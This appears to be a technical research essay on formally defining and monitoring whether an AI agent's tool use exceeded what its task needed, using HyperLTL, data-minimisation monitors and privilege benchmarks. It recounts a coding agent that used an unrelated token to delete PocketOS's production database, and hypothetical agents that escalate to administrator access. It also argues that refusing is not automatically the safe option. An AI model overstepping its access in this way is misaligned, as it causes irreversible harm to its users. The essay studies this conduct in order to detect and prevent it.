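After two failures it is about 50%, and after three about 91%. The agent learns much less from three calls within the same second, because one brief fault can cause all three errors. In the article case, the error message includes an instruction to retry after 120 seconds, which is a better guide. Unless the correction is urgent, the agent should wait that long before concluding anything.

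Other errors call for different responses. "Invalid date format" means there is a mistake in the call rather than a fault in the tool. "Permission denied" means this agent can't use the tool, but it may also mean that someone doesn't want the agent to take the action at all, which is a poor reason to try a more powerful tool. ToolPrivBench deliberately excludes permission errors.

Yang and colleagues are more lenient when they train models to prefer narrow tools. A model gets a reward of 1 for completing the task with standard tools alone. If it uses a high-privilege tool, it gets 0.3 if it has already tried every standard tool, and −1, before small adjustments, if it hasn't. The runs that get 0.3 are excessive in hindsight, since each standard tool would have worked on a second call. They still get a positive reward because the agent had made a reasonable effort. This seems sensible as a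 training signal but would be too generous as a definition of necessity, because an agent could satisfy it by calling each narrow tool once just to meet the requirement.

An agent can also do harm or use extra access while finding out whether an alternative would work. If a payment tool times out, a retry may pay the invoice twice, so the agent should first check whether the payment went through. Searching a mailbox for instructions for a narrower tool is itself a use of access. Running a delete command on real data is not a safe way to test what it does. In such cases, reading the documentation or asking someone is the better way to rule an alternative in or out.

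The EDPS also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a measure. They must supply evidence that less intrusive options would not work, and should not propose the measure until they have it. A company could require the same of its agents. A reviewer who has only the trace from run B cannot call the run excessive, but can say, in both worlds, that the agent never showed that the session was necessary. A logged error from the narrow tool would help meet the burden.

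### Starting at the beginning or at each step

Suppose an agent trying to correct an address sends the narrow tool three badly formatted edits in a row. The tool locks the record for the day, so the agent opens an administrator session to finish the job. A reviewer who judges each step only against the options available at that point will find nothing wrong with the session, because it is the narrowest option left. The reviewer will also find little wrong with the earlier calls, because they all used the tool with the least access. Every step therefore passes, even though one correctly formatted call would have fixed the address with access to only one record.

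The set of alternatives shrinks as the agent acts. Let h be the steps taken so far in environment E, and let V_E(h) be the sufficient runs available in E that begin with exactly those steps. Before the first step this is the full set V_E. Each further step can remove runs from the set but never add any, so

V_E(h) ⊆ V_E.

A run that no member of V_E beats therefore passes every later comparison too. But a run can pass a later comparison even though some member of V_E beats it. For example, an agent that has locked the narrow tool passes because it has removed the alternative run that would have shown its excess.

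ToolPrivBench's formal rule has this weakness because it judges each step separately. Once the agent has locked the narrow tool, the tool drops out of U_i(x) and the administrator session passes. This doesn't happen in the benchmark itself, where a failed call never damages a tool. With real tools, the rule must also count any tool the agent disabled as an alternative.

*PROVISO (2026)*, a method for choosing between an agent's possible actions, compares the action the agent proposes with an alternative, which can be another way of continuing from the present step. If the choice comes at the start of the task, both candidates are complete runs.

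Comparing at each step is useful for deciding what to do next. After the lockout, the agent can still choose between the administrator session and run D, which exports, wipes and reimports the whole table. Both are excessive compared with run A, so that comparison gives the agent no reason to prefer the session. Among the runs still available, the session is the better choice. An agent needs this comparison at each step to limit the damage from its mistakes, but a reviewer has to compare runs from the start to see that there was a mistake.

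Counting every run that was possible from the start of the task can be too harsh if something outside the agent's control changes. If the narrow tool goes down five minutes into the task, a faster agent might have used it in time, but nobody would call the slower one careless. Judging by foresight avoids this problem, because nobody could have predicted the failure when the task began.

### Asking the user and doing nothing

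In world 2 the narrow tool is broken, and run B has no smaller alternative among the four runs. But suppose the agent tells the employee that the tool is failing, a technician restarts it ten minutes later, and the agent finishes with run A. If this longer run counts as an available alternative, B is excessive even in world 2. Whether it counts depends on whether anyone is there to answer the agent and whether the correction can wait ten minutes.

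Asking takes up the user's time, which measures of access, deletion and spending don't capture. An agent that asks before every call may have tiny footprints and be nearly useless. Asking is most justified when a step is hard to undo or the request is ambiguous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with both features. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish, two project files and an old settings file, .env.old, which holds the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. The user's answer also tells the agent what the goal was, which it could otherwise only guess.

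Doing nothing is never a sufficient run, so it is irrelevant to judging necessity. But it is needed to judge proportionality in the narrow sense, because deciding whether run D's benefits outweigh its drawbacks requires comparing it with leaving the address wrong.

The EDPS's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) separate the questions in the same way, since they apply only to a measure that has already passed the necessity test. Lawmakers then weigh the importance of the aim against the severity of the intrusion and decide "go" or "no go". After a "no go", they can look for safeguards that would make the measure acceptable. For run D, a safeguard might be a tested backup of the table, stored elsewhere before the wipe.

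*PROVISO* includes refusal among the possible alternatives and counts the user's loss when the agent refuses. That loss can be large, for example for a patient whose medicine is due to ship tonight. Refusal should therefore be compared with the other options, not assumed to be safe.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder and its hosting company, Railway, have both published first-hand accounts.

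The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, which deleted the volume holding the production data and its backups. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything.

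In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events and confirms both the command and the token's access to the whole account. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about the options Crane had. Crane writes that all Railway tokens have full power, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

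What the agent was thinking is much less certain. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises taking such details with a grain of salt, because some of them come from the chatbot. A model would plausibly write this after a disaster whether or not a non-destructive solution existed.

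The evidence for each alternative is uneven:

| Alternative | What the accounts document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Crane | He questioned the agent after the deletion | That he could have answered at the time and resolved the mismatch |
| Correct the credential without deleting anything | No description of the mismatch detailed enough to tell | That this would have completed the task |
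| Delete through Railway's dashboard | Deletions there could be undone for 48 hours | That the agent could use the dashboard, and that any deletion would have helped |
| Stop and report the problem | The task was routine and in staging | That a delay would have cost little |

ICAEW, the accountants' body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data, though Crane's own post doesn't mention this. If ICAEW is right, the agent could almost certainly have asked Crane first.

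Whether the deletion was necessary therefore has to be partly inferred. A credential mismatch can very likely be resolved without erasing a production database, and most engineers would say so, but we can't tell from the accounts which smaller run would have finished this task. A reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the agent needs less evidence, since nothing in either account suggests that the agent had ruled out a milder fix.

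The damage also looks different in hindsight than in foresight. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane believed he had lost three months of data. Railway's recovery made the final loss much smaller, but the agent had no reason to expect that recovery. A warning was probably available in the API documentation. In *Postgress volume lost (2026)*, a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the documentation's warning that the command will "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The employee adds that the 48-hour recovery window covers only deletions made in the dashboard.

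Proportionality in the narrow sense is easier to judge, because we don't need to know how else the agent could have fixed the mismatch. Even if deleting the volume had been the only way, leaving a routine staging task unfinished was clearly better than erasing records that rental firms needed that weekend. The only possible defence is that the agent reportedly believed the volume belonged to staging, where deleting it might have done little harm. That defence fails if the agent could have checked first, and the agent admitted in its own explanation, which may not be reliable, that it didn't check.

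Qu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of overeager behaviour, and their test makes almost no use of alternative runs. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads from one of a list of sensitive places. By Crane's account, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion qualifies. Qu and colleagues do consider alternatives when they design their test cases, because they accept only tasks that an agent can complete without overstepping. Run B would still be excessive if the user had authorized the administrator session for a correction that the narrow tool could have made, but the test would miss it.

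## How can the requirement be written in logic?

A formula for necessity has to mention two runs at once, which linear temporal logic cannot do and HyperLTL can.

### Formulas about several traces

In HyperLTL, every label names the trace it belongs to. If *admin* marks a call that opens the whole table, then admin_π means that trace π makes such a call at the current step. The letter π is a variable. A formula begins by stating which traces its variables stand for, using ∀π ("for all traces π") or ∃π ("there is a trace π"). Finkbeiner gives the whole grammar in two lines:

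φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

A formula starts with any number of quantifiers (first line), followed by an ordinary LTL formula, except that each label a carries a trace variable (second line). The operators F and G are abbreviations built from this syntax.

Three labels are enough to start with in the address example. *Admin* marks a call that opens the whole table, as the administrator session and the export both do. *Delete* marks a call that deletes records. *Goal* means that the address is already correct when the step begins. After its last call, each trace continues forever with idle steps in which nothing happens. In world 1, where the narrow tool works, the four runs look like this:

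| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | goal | goal | goal |
| B | admin | | goal | goal |
| C | delete | | goal | goal |
| D | admin | delete | | goal |

The formula ∀π. F goal_π means that every run eventually corrects the address. It is true in world 1 and false in world 2, where run A never reaches the goal. The formula ∃π. (¬admin_π U goal_π) means that some run corrects the address without first opening the whole table. It is true in both worlds, because run C does so in each.

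The idle steps matter because the temporal operators move through all the traces in step. In the finite-trace version that Finkbeiner describes, evaluation stops at the end of the shortest trace. If an agent looks up the record and then opens the administrator session, a comparison with run A would miss the session call, because run A ends after one call. Wang and colleagues avoid this by repeating a trace's last entry forever. That is harmless for a robot that has reached its goal, but an agent whose last call was a deletion would appear to go on deleting.

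### The shortest path

Wang and colleagues write the shortest-path requirement for a robot as

∃π ∀π′. (start_π ∧ start_π′) ∧ F goal_π ∧ F(goal_π → F goal_π′).

The quantifiers require a path π that passes a comparison with every path π′. Both paths begin at the starting cell, and π eventually reaches the goal. The last part should ensure that π′ gets there no earlier, but as printed it is too weak. It is an implication, which is true whenever its first half is false, so it already holds at step 0 for any π that doesn't start at the goal. A path that takes a long detour to the goal would therefore satisfy the formula.

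Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020), in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, use a shorter formula that works:

∃π ∀π′. (¬goal_π′ U goal_π).

Here π must reach the goal, and π′ must not reach it earlier. Ties are allowed because the formula places no condition on π′ at the step when π arrives. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a robot moving between six rooms can reach a goal room in two moves, up and then right. This path satisfies the formula because no path gets there in one move. A three-move path fails because the two-move path reaches the goal sooner.

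The formula is mainly useful for finding a path. If the goal can be reached, a shortest path exists and the formula is true, so the user wants the solver to return the path π that makes it true. A reviewer of an agent's log already has the run and needs a formula of a different form to judge it.

### Observed runs and available runs

Let T be the set of traces that the agent has left, and E the set of traces of the runs available from the same starting point. (The previous section dealt with which runs belong in E.) Hsu and colleagues let each quantifier range over its own set of traces. They needed this to check whether a queue that several programs use at once behaves like a queue that handles one operation at a time. It also suits the agent:

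∀π ∈ T. ∀π′ ∈ E. F admin_π → ¬(¬admin_π′ U goal_π′).

The formula means that if the agent used administrator access, no available run reaches the goal without it. The part in brackets describes a run π′ that reaches the goal without opening the whole table at any earlier step.

T and E have to be separate sets, or the agent that always takes run B would pass again. Hsu and colleagues show that merging them and labeling each trace as observed or available is equivalent to using two sets.

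Suppose the agent takes run B in world 1. B opens the whole table at step 0, but run A reaches the goal without doing so. The formula is therefore false, which correctly indicates a violation.

In world 2 run A never reaches the goal, so it no longer counts against B. But run C still does, because it never opens the whole table. The formula is therefore false in world 2 as well, even though B is not excessive there. It covers only one amount, so an alternative can save on access by deleting something and still count against the agent. The alternative must avoid deletions too:

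∀π ∈ T. ∀π′ ∈ E. F admin_π → ¬((¬admin_π′ ∧ ¬delete_π′) U goal_π′).

Now run B gets the right verdict in both worlds. Run A still shows the violation in world 1. In world 2, run C deletes a record and run D opens the whole table, so neither counts against B.

An engineer can check the two halves of this formula separately, because one is only about π and the other only about π′. The formula holds if the agent never opened the whole table, or if every available run that reaches the goal opens the table or deletes something first. The available runs need checking only once for each starting point, with an ordinary LTL check on a model of the tools. If some run reaches the goal without either kind of call, the check returns it as a counterexample, and any log from that starting point containing an *admin* call is a violation. If there is no such run, the formula allows *admin* calls.

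### Two finite traces prove a violation

A reviewer can prove that run B was excessive in world 1 using only the first step of B and the trace of A up to the corrected address. Nothing that happens later in either run can undo the violation. Computer scientists call a requirement *2-safety* if every violation can be proved this way, with at most two finite traces.

Proving that a run complied takes longer than proving a violation. To show that B was acceptable in world 2, one has to rule out every run in E, which may contain very many. The second trace proves a violation only if it belongs to E, which an engineer can establish by trying the run on a copy of the table and tools.

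Some secrecy policies compare runs but don't have this form. They require that for every trace, the system can also produce a matching one. A finite set of traces can't prove a violation of such a policy, because the system might still produce the matching trace in another run.

### Comparing amounts

The formula with *admin* and *delete* still gives the wrong result for run D in world 2. It passes D, which opens the whole table, because no available run avoids both kinds of call. But run B corrects the address with the same access and no deletions, at one four-hundredth of the price. To classify D as excessive, the formula has to compare how much each run used.

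It can count up to a fixed limit by referring to itself. Let R_k mean that a trace reaches the goal after at most k delete calls:

R_0 = ¬delete U goal

R_k = ¬delete U (goal ∨ (delete ∧ X R_(k−1)))

Each deletion call lowers the limit for the rest of the trace by one. Finkbeiner uses a similar recursion to require that any two messages in an error-resistant code differ in at least d places. But R_k counts calls, so the single wipe in run D counts as one deletion even though it deletes 50,000 records.

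It is easier to have the trace keep running totals. Let over(i, m)_π mean that, when the current step begins, run π has used more than m of amount i. Necessity for several amounts then becomes

∀π ∈ T. ∀π′ ∈ E. ¬F(goal_π′ ∧ N ∧ S),

where

N: for every i and m, over(i, m)_π′ → over(i, m)_π

S: for some j and m, over(j, m)_π ∧ ¬over(j, m)_π′

N holds when π′ has used no more than π of anything, and S holds when π′ has used less than π of something. The whole formula means that no available run is ever at the goal with a smaller footprint than the observed run. D now violates the formula in world 2 because B is at the goal with a smaller footprint, while B satisfies it. The formula is still a 2-safety property because a violation appears at a definite step of two traces.

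"For every m" has to stand for a finite list of thresholds. With 50,000 records, comparing reach exactly takes 50,000 thresholds, or 16 labels if the total is stored as a binary number. Coarser thresholds can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run. With thresholds at 1, 100 and 10,000, a reach of 200 records looks the same as a reach of 9,000. A run that opened 9,000 records would then pass even if 200 had been enough, and it could count as smaller than a 200-record run if it cost a cent less.

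Plain HyperLTL cannot compare totals that have no upper limit, because a finite-state automaton can check the part of a formula after the quantifiers, and such an automaton cannot track a difference that may grow forever. Finkbeiner mentions that HyperLTL also cannot express that all runs do something by a common deadline, such as closing their administrator sessions, unless the formula specifies the deadline.

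Totals across several traces are also hard to express. In *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Frenkel and Atzmon (2027) write nine planning problems for groups of robots or trains as formulas in HyperLTL and a close extension of it. These formulas can require that the last robot arrives as early as possible, because all the traces advance together. Neither logic can express minimizing the sum of the path lengths, because that requires adding arrival times from different traces. Limiting the combined spending of an agent and its helper agents would raise the same problem if each helper had its own trace. The simplest solution is for the harness to record their total spending.

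### Judging a call at the moment it is made

The formulas so far compare whole runs from the start. A branching-time logic can instead consider all the ways of continuing from a given moment. It adds the operators A, "on every continuation from here", and E, "on some continuation from here" (not to be confused with the set E). The requirement for a broad call is then

A G(admin → ¬E((¬admin ∧ ¬delete) U goal)).

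The agent may open the whole table only if every way of reaching the goal from that point includes a deletion or a call that opens the table. The operator E must range over continuations from the state just before the call, when the agent can still do something else. If the state already included the call, every continuation would contain it and the formula would always be true.

This version can give a different verdict from the comparison of whole runs. Like any step-by-step test, it passes the agent that locked the narrow tool and then opened the administrator session. But it is stricter about repeated calls. Suppose an agent in world 2 opens the session, then opens it again while it is still open. The agent could have made the edit instead of the second call. The formula with only *admin* and *delete* misses this because it doesn't count how many times the agent opened the table.

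HyperLTL can express the same condition by comparing runs that agree up to the broad call:

∀π ∈ T. ∀π′ ∈ E. ¬(same U (admin_π ∧ ((¬admin_π′ ∧ ¬delete_π′) U goal_π′))),

where *same* means that both traces record the same call and result at this step. This assumes that the same calls always lead to the same state. Here the traces really do have to advance together, because the formula looks for the point where they part.

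Planning researchers use a closely related concept called an *action landmark*, which is an action that every successful plan contains. If the agent in world 2 had no way to delete anything, runs C and D would be impossible and opening the administrator session would be a landmark. With deletion available, no single action is a landmark, because runs B, C and D have no call in common. But every successful run opens the whole table or deletes something, and planners call such a set of alternatives a *disjunctive landmark*.

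To test whether an action is a landmark, one can remove it from the model and ask a planner for a plan. If the planner finds one, the action was avoidable, and the plan shows how to avoid it. A quicker test ignores that actions can make facts false, which can only make the task easier. If the easier task has no solution without the action, the action is certainly a landmark, but if it does have one, the test is inconclusive.

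If a broad call is a landmark, the agent could not have avoided it. Other broad calls may also be part of a run that is not excessive. In world 2, for example, the agent can avoid the administrator session only by deleting something.

### Experiments with path planning

A model checker is a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies a logical formula. The published experiments most closely related to necessity are about shortest paths for robots on square grids with obstacles.

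Wang and colleagues translated the problem into logical constraints for a general-purpose solver. Hsu and colleagues built HyperQube, which writes out the first k steps of each trace as one large formula with quantifiers over true-or-false variables. In *AutoHyper*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) translated the model and the formula into automata. Their method is complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it gives a verdict for every HyperLTL formula on every finite model. HyperQube examines only k steps, so it can fail to reach a verdict. The table gives the time in seconds for the shortest-path problem.

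| Grid | Steps | Method of Wang and colleagues, run by Hsu and colleagues | HyperQube, run by Hsu and colleagues | HyperQube, run by Beutner and Finkbeiner | AutoHyper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 8.64 | 1.87 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 20 × 20 | 40 | 131.06 | 16.69 | 168.1 | 1.50 |
| 40 × 40 | 80 | 1,166.11 | 71.79 | over 1,200 | 22.70 |
| 60 × 60 | 120 | 4,892.86 | 226.66 | over 1,200 | 88.83 |

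The step limit applies only to the first three columns of times, because AutoHyper doesn't need one. HyperQube's times differ widely between the two papers, perhaps partly because Beutner and Finkbeiner used a different computer with half the memory. For the oldest method on the largest grid, Wang and colleagues reported 244 seconds, whereas Hsu and colleagues measured 532 seconds for the solver and another 4,361 for generating its input. AutoHyper was the fastest in every row, but it only reports whether a path exists. Beutner and Finkbeiner explain how one could also extract the path. They also found that HyperQube had given two wrong verdicts on other problems.

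These were small problems. AutoHyper's model of the largest grid had 404 states, and a table of 50,000 records can have vastly more possible states. Beutner and Finkbeiner concede that the approach can't compete with dedicated planning programs. Frenkel and Atzmon, who ran no experiments, also write that checking such formulas with current tools is not an efficient way to solve planning problems.

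The formulas for necessity should be easier to check because they use only ∀. The shortest-path formula switches from ∃ to ∀, and each such switch makes the worst case exponentially harder. According to Hsu and colleagues, a checker can handle two ∀ quantifiers by running two copies of an n-state model side by side, which takes at most n² combined states. With one switch, it can need n · 2ⁿ states. For a model with 404 states, the first figure is about 163,000 and the second has 125 digits. AutoHyper took 89 seconds, so the worst case does not always occur in practice, but the formula with only ∀ avoids that risk.

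### What checking a real agent would take

A reviewer can apply these formulas to an agent's logs without modeling the language model itself. T consists of traces that already exist, so only E has to be modeled, which requires a description of the tools and a test of whether the goal was met.

The description of the agent's tools has to state when each call succeeds, what it changes and how much it adds to each amount. Existing HyperLTL checkers require this in low-level formats for automata, circuits or state machines. In *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, Macedo and Pacheco (2025) extended Alloy, a language for describing software designs, so that users can specify operations with their conditions and effects, which is close to how one would describe an agent's tools.

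Macedo and Pacheco's main example is a system for reviewing conference papers. They required that if the papers assigned to one reviewer get the same reviews in two traces, those papers also get the same decisions. The tool found no violation when the editor always picked the most favourable recommendation. They then changed one line so that the editor could pick any of the submitted recommendations. The tool returned two traces in which a paper had the same reviews, one for acceptance and one for major revision, but received different decisions. Someone checking an agent's log would want a counterexample of this kind, with the observed run next to the smaller one.

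The check covered at most three reviewers and three articles. A similar check for the address example might use a table of three records. If the tools treat all records alike, three could be enough to show that the narrow tool suffices. The check would not reveal whether a tool fails on tables with more than 10,000 rows.

The person writing the model may not know whether the narrow tool was working. They can include both possibilities as starting states and count an alternative only if it succeeds from each. Wang and colleagues use such a formula for robots whose starting position is uncertain. In their example, "up, then right" reaches a goal room from either of two rooms. But a path in their method is a fixed sequence of actions. "Try the narrow tool, open the administrator session, make the edit" succeeds from both starting states, but it opens the session even when the narrow tool has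 already corrected the address. A real agent checks for an error message before opening the session, so the model of E must allow for choices that depend on earlier results.

In the address example, a program can easily test whether the goal is met by comparing the field with the new address. The label can also include a deadline, such as before the five o'clock parcel leaves. No program can reliably set the label for a request such as "tidy this folder", so a person has to decide which final states count as tidy before the formula has a definite truth value.

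## What can a monitor detect while the agent is running?

A monitor watches runs step by step and reports that a requirement is violated, reports that it is satisfied, or gives no verdict. It should report that a requirement is violated or satisfied only when nothing that happens later could change the answer. Among the requirements for which researchers have worked out what a monitor can detect, the closest to requiring that an agent use only what its task needs is *data minimisation*, a principle of European data-protection law that lets an organization collect only as much personal data as its purpose needs.

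### Salaries that a program doesn't need to know

Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Data Minimisation*, study a program that decides whether an employee qualifies for a benefit. The employee enters a salary between $0 and $100,000. The program outputs "true" if the salary is below $10,000 and "false" otherwise. The monitor sees each input with its output. Suppose three employees use the program one after another:

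| Executions so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 5,000 → true | none |
| 5,000 → true; 11,000 → false | none |
| 5,000 → true; 11,000 → false; 6,500 → true | violation |

The salaries 5,000 and 6,500 give the same output, so the program didn't need to know which of the two an employee earns. Pinisetty and colleagues call a program b *minimal* for a set of inputs if

b(x) ≠ b(y) for any two different inputs x and y in the set.

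Two different inputs that give the same output prove that the program isn't minimal, and no later execution can change that. The program is at fault rather than either execution, because a salary of 5,000 is no more data than a salary of 6,500. A single agent run, by contrast, is at fault as soon as someone finds a smaller run that completes the same task.

Proving that a program is minimal is much harder. After salaries of 5,000 and 11,000, the monitor has found no violation, but the next salary may reveal one. Pinisetty and colleagues show that the monitor can report that the program is minimal only if it knows the complete, finite list of possible inputs and has seen every one. Employees will rarely enter every possible salary, but a tester can do so before the program goes into use and will have a verdict by the end of the list.

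The same exhaustive test shows how to collect less data. It groups inputs that give the same output and picks one input to represent each group. For salaries from 1 to 30,000, the tool Pinisetty and colleagues built found two groups, divided at 10,000. A filter on the employee's computer can then replace the real salary with its group's representative, for example 9,999 or 30,000, without changing anyone's benefits.

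With a filter of this kind in place, the exhaustive test gave a verdict of satisfied, but the monitor never reached one in simulated live use. Only two different inputs arrived, and they gave different outputs. A live monitor therefore judges the program and the filter together. Similarly, if a harness refuses every broad call, a monitor that sees only the executed calls cannot distinguish a careful model from a careless one.

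### Two sources of data

Another program from Pinisetty and colleagues takes an age and a salary, and outputs "true" if the salary is below $10,000 or the age is above 60. Requiring a different output for every different input would be too strict here. The program needs to distinguish ages 45 and 65, for example, because the difference changes the output for someone who earns $11,000, though not for someone who earns $5,000.

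*Distributed minimality* allows for this. It requires that any two values from one source lead to different outputs for at least one choice of the other inputs. But this makes violations harder to detect. Suppose the monitor observes two employees who earn $11,000, aged 45 and 50, and both get "false". That doesn't prove that the difference between 45 and 50 never affects the output, because it might at some other salary. Pinisetty and colleagues conclude that a monitor can detect a violation only if the set of possible inputs is known and finite, and the monitor has observed all of them.

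They therefore also define a stricter version, under which any two inputs that differ in one place must give different outputs. The two employees who earn $11,000 are then enough to prove a violation. But two employees who both earn $5,000 and are 45 and 65 years old would also prove one, even though there is a good reason for the program to distinguish those ages. The stricter version is easier to monitor because it ignores such reasons, but it therefore rejects some programs that collect nothing unnecessary.

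### A requirement that no monitor can settle

Distributed minimality is hard to monitor because it requires that for all executions of one kind *there is* an execution of another kind. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove exactly when a simple requirement of this form defeats every monitor. In HyperLTL, the logic for comparing traces, the requirement is

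∀π. ∃π′. G match(π, π′).

Every trace π must have a partner π′ that matches it at every step. Whether two traces match at a step depends only on their entries at that step. Two properties of the matching rule decide the result:

- The rule is *reflexive* if every possible entry matches itself.
- The rule is *serial* if every possible entry matches at least one possible entry.

A requirement is *monitorable* if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Stucki and colleagues prove that the formula above is non-monitorable exactly when the rule is serial and not reflexive.

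Suppose a company wants its agent to treat premium and ordinary customers alike. It requires that for every run there is another with the same calls for a customer of the other class. Two entries match if they record the same call but different classes. This matching relation isn't reflexive, because no entry differs in class from itself. It is serial, because changing the class in any entry gives one that matches it. So no monitor that watches only the runs can ever report that the requirement has been violated or satisfied.

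The proof starts from any finite set of unfinished traces that the monitor may have seen. The system could still satisfy the requirement by going on to produce every possible trace, since the rule is serial and each trace would then have a partner. The system could also still break the requirement, because the rule isn't reflexive and so some entry v doesn't match itself. If the traces are extended to the same length and then all continue with v, no trace has a partner at that step. Both outcomes remain possible whatever the monitor has seen, so it can never give a verdict.

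Conversely, if the rule is reflexive, every trace is its own partner, so the requirement always holds. If the rule isn't serial, some entry has no possible match, so a single trace containing it proves a violation.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) likewise finds that hardly any formula that mixes ∀ and ∃ is monitorable if the number of runs is unlimited. Limiting the number of runs removes the difficulty, because a run that still lacks a partner when the last run ends can never get one. A company could therefore check the rule about customer classes for one month's finished runs, but the result would cover only that month.

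### Letting the monitor analyse the program

The proof assumes that the system could still produce any trace. A real program can't, and someone who has read its code may know which traces are impossible. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor *black-box* if it uses no information about how the system works, *white-box* if it has the exact set of traces the system can produce, and *gray-box* if it has an approximation of that set.

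In the example with salary and age, the code compares the age only with 60. Ages 45 and 50 therefore give the same result at every salary, so the two employees who earn $11,000 now prove a violation. Stucki and colleagues show that for any program that is not distributed minimal, some finite set of executions proves the violation to a monitor that knows exactly what the program can do.

No algorithm can work this out for every program, however. Stucki and colleagues therefore require only that a monitor be *sound*, meaning that it never gives a verdict that later executions could overturn. It may return "no verdict" whenever the analysis fails. Their monitor collects pairs of inputs while the program is in use. For each pair, it checks whether any choice of the other inputs would lead to different outputs. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers to find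 the conditions for each path through the code, and a solver that checks whether those conditions can hold together.

Soundness alone is a low standard, since a monitor that always returns "no verdict" meets it. A useful monitor also has to detect a reasonable share of real violations.

### Which results apply to agents

The formula for necessity requires that no available run reach the goal with a smaller footprint than an observed run. It contains only universal quantifiers (∀), so the theorem of Stucki and colleagues doesn't rule out monitoring it. Two traces are enough to prove a violation, as with the salaries 5,000 and 6,500.

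The second trace can be hard to obtain. Employees have different salaries, so ordinary use produces revealing pairs of executions. Pinisetty and colleagues can record all the executions as one long trace and search it for a pair. But an agent that corrects every address through an administrator session (run B) never produces the run through the narrow tool (run A) that would show the excess.

If the agent occasionally takes a smaller run from the same starting point, a monitor should store it. Storing every trace would soon become impractical, so Finkbeiner and colleagues discard any trace that places weaker requirements on future traces than one already stored. For footprints, the monitor would need to keep only the successful runs for which no other successful run has a smaller footprint. After a thousand corrections by run B and one by run A, all from equivalent starting points, it could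 keep A's footprint and discard the rest.

Confirming that an agent complies is harder still. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no finite set of observations can confirm a formula whose only quantifiers are ∀, unless the formula is true of every system. A violating pair may still appear however many harmless traces the monitor has seen. So even after a year without violations, a monitor can't certify that an agent will never do more than its task needs.

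A reviewer who knows every run that was available to the agent can confirm that a single finished run was not excessive.

### Observed and constructed traces

If the agent doesn't produce the second trace, the monitor can get it from somewhere else. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, distinguish *observed traces*, which come from the system, from *constructed traces*, which come from a *generator*. A generator is a function that takes observed traces and returns a set of traces to compare them with. For an agent, the formula for necessity becomes

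∀π ∈ T. ∀π′ ∈ g(π). ¬F(goal_π′ ∧ N ∧ S),

where T is the set of observed traces and g(π) is the set of runs that the generator g proposes for π. As before, N means that π′ has used no more of anything than π, and S means that it has used less of something. For each observed trace, the monitor calls the generator and passes each resulting pair to an ordinary monitor for formulas with only ∀. It can do this while the run is still going on.

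Chalupa and colleagues require that a generator be *monotonic*, meaning that as the observed trace grows, the constructed traces may grow too, but none may disappear. This suits judgments of necessity well because if the generator constructs run A at the start, run A stays in the comparison even after the agent locks the narrow tool.

Chalupa and colleagues tested generators in four experiments, one of which involved a robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot receives a secret target cell and a public list of areas to pass through, and an observer sees which area it is in at each step. The robot leaks information if two runs with the same public list look different to the observer. Without a generator, the monitor had to wait until two such runs occurred. That could take hundreds of runs, and for lists of more than nine areas the monitor found no leak within the limit of 2,048 runs. With a generator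 that sampled further runs with the same list, the monitor typically detected the leak after one or two observed runs.

In a similar experiment, a robot had to hide where it started, so each run needed another run that looked the same but involved different moves. A generator that returned one suitable run was much faster than one that returned every run that looked the same. Proving that an agent's run was excessive also takes only one smaller run, so a generator for agents doesn't need to list every smaller run.

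In another experiment, several programs added numbers to a queue while others removed them. The generator searched for an order in which the same operations could have happened one by one. This took 1.97 seconds with two programs adding and two removing 200 numbers each, and 25.20 seconds with 600 numbers each. With 800, it exceeded the 30-second limit. Chalupa and colleagues then added another generator that checked the proposed order by carrying it out on an independent implementation of the queue. This check added no measurable time. A monitor for agents could likewise combine a slow search for an alternative with a quick test of whether it works.

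The last experiment tested 30 small C or C++ programs against a secrecy requirement of the form "for any two traces there is a third". A monitor without a generator searched for the third trace among 200 observed ones and reported a violation if it wasn't there. On at least six programs the report was a false alarm, because a generator based on symbolic execution found the missing trace. The generator also made the monitor faster on many programs, cutting the time from 3.38 to 0.09 seconds in one case. On another program the time rose from 8.48 to 24.55 seconds because there were many paths to search.

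A missing trace has the opposite effect for necessity, which requires that no smaller run exists. If a smaller run exists and the monitor fails to find it, the monitor misses a violation rather than reporting a false one. False alarms come from traces that the generator shouldn't have proposed.

### When an alarm can be trusted

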